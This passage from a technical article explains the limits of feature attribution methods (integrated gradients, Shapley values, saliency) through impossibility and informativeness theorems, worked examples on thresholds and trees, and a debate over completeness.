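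The last function gets a score of 0 even though its output is the most sensitive of the four. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. That conclusion doesn't follow without further knowledge of the model.

The general proof uses the same trick. It constructs a function that has the desired behaviour inside the range and follows a straight line from the edge of the range towards the baseline. The slope of that line determines the output at the baseline, and so the score. Since the slope can take any value, any local behaviour is compatible with any score.

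Functions with jumps don't avoid the problem. Integrated gradients is not complete on a step function, so the theorem does not strictly apply, but the method returns 0 for every step function and so can't tell them apart. The exact scores for trees are complete, so the problem returns. For example, two trees might both go from 0 to 1 at x = 0.5. At x = 1.1, one then rises to 2 and the other falls to 0. Both get an exact score of 1 at x = 1, so the score doesn't show which way the output will change.

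The theorem assumes continuous inputs, though Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values. It has little bearing on a single bit, which has only one other value, because a user can run the model with that value and see how the output changes.

### When the gradient escapes

The slope column in the table shows the correct direction for every function. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes, a test based on the gradient can separate sensitive models from insensitive ones without error, while complete and linear methods still do no better than guessing. The gradient test doesn't use a baseline, and its success follows from the definition of a derivative. When an input moves by a small step h, the output changes by about the slope times h, and the error shrinks faster than h does.

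What counts as a "small enough" step depends on the model. The proposition states one step size for a whole class of models, but the proof chooses the size after fixing the model. The result therefore holds for each model separately, but no single step size works for a class as broad as all piecewise-linear functions. For any step size the user chooses, that class contains a function that stays flat for half the step and then climbs steeply. Its gradient at the input is 0, just like a constant function's. A model with a steep threshold just beyond the applicant's income behaves this way.

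### Average cases and eight datasets

Worst-case rates would matter less if the bad models were rare. To check this, Bilodeau and colleagues consider the functions axⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They conclude that the score and the slope have opposite signs for between 25% and 50% of these functions. Their calculation assumes that the baselines average zero, but the statement of the result omits this condition. With n = 2 and baselines split equally between 0.8 and −0.8, which average zero, the signs disagree for about 31% of the functions. With the single baseline 0.8, they disagree for about 2%, because the average slope over a short path is close to the slope at its end.

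They also ran experiments on five tabular datasets (wines, credit approvals, chess positions, proteins and abalone) and three image datasets (handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10). For each dataset, they trained ten networks and explained 20 test examples. They tested whether the scores predicted if raising a feature increased the output more than lowering it did, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. To find the right answers, they made 20 copies of each example and moved the feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction.

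Integrated gradients and Shapley values performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Saliency, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method performed close to random guessing on images.

However, the first task was not a fair test of integrated gradients. The method multiplies the average gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline, which can be negative. For F(x) = 2x with baseline 0 and input −1, the score is −2, although raising x raises the output. Bilodeau and colleagues took a positive score to mean that raising the feature helps, so they would have misread this score even though the model is linear. They used two baselines. Each feature's average creates this problem for every below-average value, while each feature's minimum avoids it, and they report that the minimum generally did better. Dividing each score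 by the difference from the baseline would have been a fairer test. The theorem still holds, because it covers any decision rule.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on changed inputs. Suppose the user wants to know whether the output changes by at least ε when an input rises by up to δ, and knows that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. The test runs the model at n random points in the range and reports a change if it sees one. It never raises a false alarm, and they give its chance of detecting a real change as at least

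1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs would detect a real change 92% of the time. If ten inputs can change together, the fraction 2ε/(Lδ) must be raised to the tenth power, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that 90% detection takes roughly 20,000 runs.

These figures are too optimistic because the proof omits changes at the edge of the range. If the output starts to move only when the input has risen by 0.04, 20% of random points reveal the change, not 40%. A 90% chance of detecting the change then takes 11 runs for one input and more than 22 million for ten. Systematically testing three well-placed values per input always detects the change, and takes only 3 runs for one input and 3¹⁰ = 59,049 for ten.

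The guarantee depends on L, so thresholds require more runs. The sigmoid with slope factor 1,000 has a maximum slope of 250, which raises the number of evenly spaced runs for one input from 3 to about 625. A true jump has no finite L, and a narrow leaf of a tree could lie between any two points the user tries. But a program can read a tree's thresholds and test one point in each interval. Discrete inputs are often even easier, since in silico mutagenesis can try every alternative base.

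### When an explanation is informative

Bilodeau and colleagues assume that the user has already chosen a question. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an explanation gives the user any information about the model's other predictions.

The user starts with a class of models they consider possible. Seeing the prediction for one input narrows the class to models that make that prediction, and seeing the explanation narrows it further to models that would also receive that explanation. The explanation is informative if there is some chance that, on a random sample of other data points, the remaining models can no longer produce a pattern of predictions that was possible before the user saw the explanation.

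A user who knows that a model is linear can determine it completely from its gradient and one prediction. This fails if the model is only approximately linear, because small, rapid oscillations can change the gradient greatly while barely changing the predictions. For example, the function x + 0.001 × sin(5000x) never differs from x by more than 0.001, but its slope varies between −4 and 6.

Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function. Any model that makes the observed prediction can be changed smoothly inside a tiny ball around the input so that it also has the observed gradient. The sample points almost surely lie outside a small enough ball, so the predictions on them don't change. Every pattern of predictions on these points that was possible before the explanation is therefore still possible after it. Limiting how steep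 the function can be doesn't help, because the slope can still change direction within a very short distance.

Gradients become informative if the user knows limits on both slope and curvature. If the gradient never changes by more than β times the distance moved, the output after a step of size h differs from the straight-line prediction by at most βh²/2. With a slope of 1 and β = 4, any increase in the input smaller than 0.5 must raise the output.

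A function with a kink violates the curvature limit, so this guarantee does not cover ReLU networks in general. However, Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are informative on piecewise-linear functions if the user knows where the pieces are. A function with a jump violates both limits. The steep sigmoid satisfies them only with a β of about 96,000, and the straight-line prediction is then guaranteed to be accurate to within 0.01 only for steps up to about 0.0005.

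Another option is to give the user the gradient together with a radius and a limit on how fast the gradient changes within that radius. Günther and colleagues show that this makes the gradient informative. The same idea makes a saliency of zero useful at a threshold. A rejected applicant can conclude almost nothing from a zero gradient at their own income, but if they know the gradient is 0 for every income within $5,000 of theirs, they can conclude that no smaller raise would change the decision. Establishing the radius is easy for a tree with known splits and much harder for a large network.

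#### Which results cover integrated gradients

Günther and colleagues prove their gradient theorems for the gradient at one point. They mention integrated gradients as a variant and say that many of their negative results carry over to anything derived from the raw gradient. But integrated gradients is computed from gradients along a whole path, so it can't be derived from the gradient at the input alone. It therefore requires a separate argument, and the conclusion is different for one class of functions.

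| What the user knows about the model | Gradient at the input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| It is differentiable | Uninformative | Uninformative |
| It also has a known slope limit | Uninformative | Informative about outputs near the baseline |
| It also has a known curvature limit | Informative about outputs near the input | Informative about outputs near the baseline |
| It is a decision tree | Uninformative | Uninformative, because the score is always 0 |

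For the first row, suppose the model has at least two input features. A random sample then almost surely misses the straight line from the baseline to the input. A differentiable model can therefore make any predictions at the sample points while keeping the same values near that line, and so the same scores.

The second row follows from completeness. Subtracting the sum of the scores from the prediction gives the output at the baseline, and a slope limit then restricts the outputs near the baseline. The scores therefore count as informative, but they may not show whether the output rises or falls at the input, which is what the loan applicant wanted to know. For this reason, Günther and colleagues describe informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

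Shapley values are also provably uninformative on trees of unlimited depth. The proof covers the version that averages over the data. Its values depend only on the average output and on the outputs at points that share at least one coordinate with the input. A deep tree can put a tiny leaf around each sample point that avoids all of those points, so it can make any predictions on the sample without changing the Shapley values. The same argument applies to exact path scores, which depend only on outputs along the path.

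If the tree has depth K, it has at most 2ᴷ leaves. A large enough sample can use up all of them, so none remain for adjusting the Shapley values, which then become informative. This helps less with boosted ensembles, because a single tree equivalent to 200 shallow trees could have to be very deep. Günther and colleagues prove that on these unrestricted classes any finite number of explanations is still uninformative, so collecting more does not solve the problem.

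### Useful advice cannot always change smoothly

In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove that, for some continuous models, no attribution method can meet two requirements for giving advice at once. The first is that, whenever the user can make a change that would produce the result they want, the attribution points towards such a change. The second is that attributions are continuous, so that people with nearly identical data get nearly identical advice.

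One of their examples is a website that accepts a profile photo only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. Let d be the person's brightness minus the background's, and suppose the site accepts photos with d at or below −0.5, or at or above 0.5. The user can change d by at most 0.6. At d = −0.3, the user can get the photo accepted only by lowering d, so the attribution has to be negative. At d = 0.3, the user has to raise d, so the attribution has to be positive. A continuous attribution must therefore equal zero somewhere between these two points. Zero is wrong there, because at every point between them the user can change d enough to get the photo accepted.

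A single income threshold creates no such conflict, because "raise your income" is useful advice for every rejected applicant within reach of the threshold. Saliency's score of 0 for income is therefore a fault of the method in this case.

More generally, Fokkema and colleagues prove that both properties are possible if the accepted inputs form a convex set, where the straight line between any two accepted inputs contains only accepted inputs. The attribution can then point to the nearest accepted input. For example, the accepted set is convex if a rule requires both of two features to reach 0.5. Applicants at (0.30, 0.31) and (0.31, 0.30) would get nearly the same advice, to raise their features by (0.20, 0.19) and (0.19, 0.20). Exact path scores from a baseline of (1, 1) would attribute the rejection entirely to the first feature for the first applicant and entirely to the second feature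 for the second applicant. If it is enough for either feature to reach 0.5, the accepted set is not convex. The first applicant would then reach the nearest accepted input by raising the second feature by 0.19, and the second applicant by raising the first feature by 0.19.

Fokkema and colleagues suggest reporting every useful direction as a set. The photo site could tell users near d = 0 that either lightening or darkening the background would work. If only one direction can be reported, Fokkema and colleagues would prioritize usefulness over continuity.

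### Worst cases and trained models

The theorems cover every model in a class, and training does not select for the worst one. In the planted-word tests, integrated gradients always ranked the marker word first on an LSTM with the one-token rule, so scores from trained models can be informative. But the theorems show that a user can't rely on this without knowing more about the model. Günther and colleagues say that explanations remain useful for debugging and exploring data, where an occasional wrong conclusion may do little harm. They are more concerned about high-risk decisions where people expect reliable explanations.

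A user can avoid the theorems' limits by assuming a narrower class of models, provided the model in use belongs to that class. If the model is linear, for example, dividing a feature's integrated gradients attribution by the feature's distance from the baseline gives the exact slope. High test accuracy does not narrow the class in this way, because it does not determine how the model behaves between or beyond the test points.

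Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, defend the gradient for differentiable models with continuous inputs. They call a method faithful if the sign of each feature's score matches the direction in which the output moves when that feature increases slightly. They prove that the gradient is faithful and that no faithful method can give a score with the opposite sign to the gradient. They also prove that only the gradient predicts the effect of a small input change with an error that shrinks faster than the change itself.

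These results are correct, but they come close to restating the definition of a derivative. A user who wants to divide the output's difference from a baseline among the inputs needs something else. Faithfulness near the input can also be of little use. At 0.1 below its threshold, the steep sigmoid has a gradient of about 4 × 10⁻⁴¹. The sign is correct, as it is everywhere because the function always rises, but the gradient's size gives no indication that increasing the input by 0.2 raises the output from almost 0 to almost 1.

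Potyka and colleagues compared attribution scores with the weights of logistic regression models on three datasets. The gradient's rank correlation with the weights was 1.000 on all three, while the correlation for Shapley values was between −0.07 and 0.27. The gradient was certain to reach 1.000, because each partial derivative is the weight multiplied by a positive number that is the same for all features. Shapley values also depend on how far each feature is from its baseline, so a low correlation with the weights doesn't make them wrong.

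Potyka and colleagues attribute the gradient's poor reputation to tests on words and pixels, which take discrete values. They accept that there are good reasons to replace the gradient when inputs are discrete or the model is not differentiable. Their argument therefore doesn't extend to thresholds, trees or DNA.

### Is completeness worth wanting?

Completeness ties integrated gradients to the baseline, and so to the impossibility theorem. One response is to give up completeness. People disputed whether to do so after *Interpretability*, a post by Apollo Research on the forum LessWrong, defended integrated gradients for measuring how strongly the features in one layer of a network affect those in the next.

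The post lists four standard requirements, including completeness, and adds a fifth, that scores should behave sensibly when the axes used to describe a layer are rotated. It argues that only integrated gradients satisfies all five. The fifth requirement makes sense for hidden layers, which have no natural axes, but is less compelling for inputs such as income and savings. The post also acknowledges that its authors know of no principled way to choose the baseline.

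One commenter replied that nobody needs completeness, and saw no reason to care about the derivative at the baseline. One of the post's authors answered, without much confidence, that scores hardly count as attributions without some such limit on their total. Someone in the thread also asked whether the objection applied to Shapley values, which are complete too.

Much of the disagreement comes from using "importance" to mean two things that no single number can measure. A bank that has to explain why an applicant scored 40 points below the average needs contributions that add up to 40. An applicant deciding what to change needs to know how each change would affect the score, and contributions that add up to the gap can mislead them about that.

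Completeness is also useful in practice on functions with jumps, because a user can tell from the completeness gap that integrated gradients has missed a jump. Sarpong and Commey argue in favour of axioms that a proof of completeness is a fact about the method and doesn't depend on a particular dataset. The proof still depends on the type of function, as the step function shows.

Agreement between complete methods is weaker evidence than it looks. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that the standard axioms tend to force methods towards similar attributions, so two methods may agree because they share assumptions.

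Large positive and negative scores can also cancel and still give the correct total. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) proposes a stricter axiom, under which the absolute values of the scores must also sum to the absolute change in output. This would catch some spurious cancellation, but it is too strict as a general rule. For x₁ − x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the output doesn't change, but the two inputs do contribute 1 and −1.
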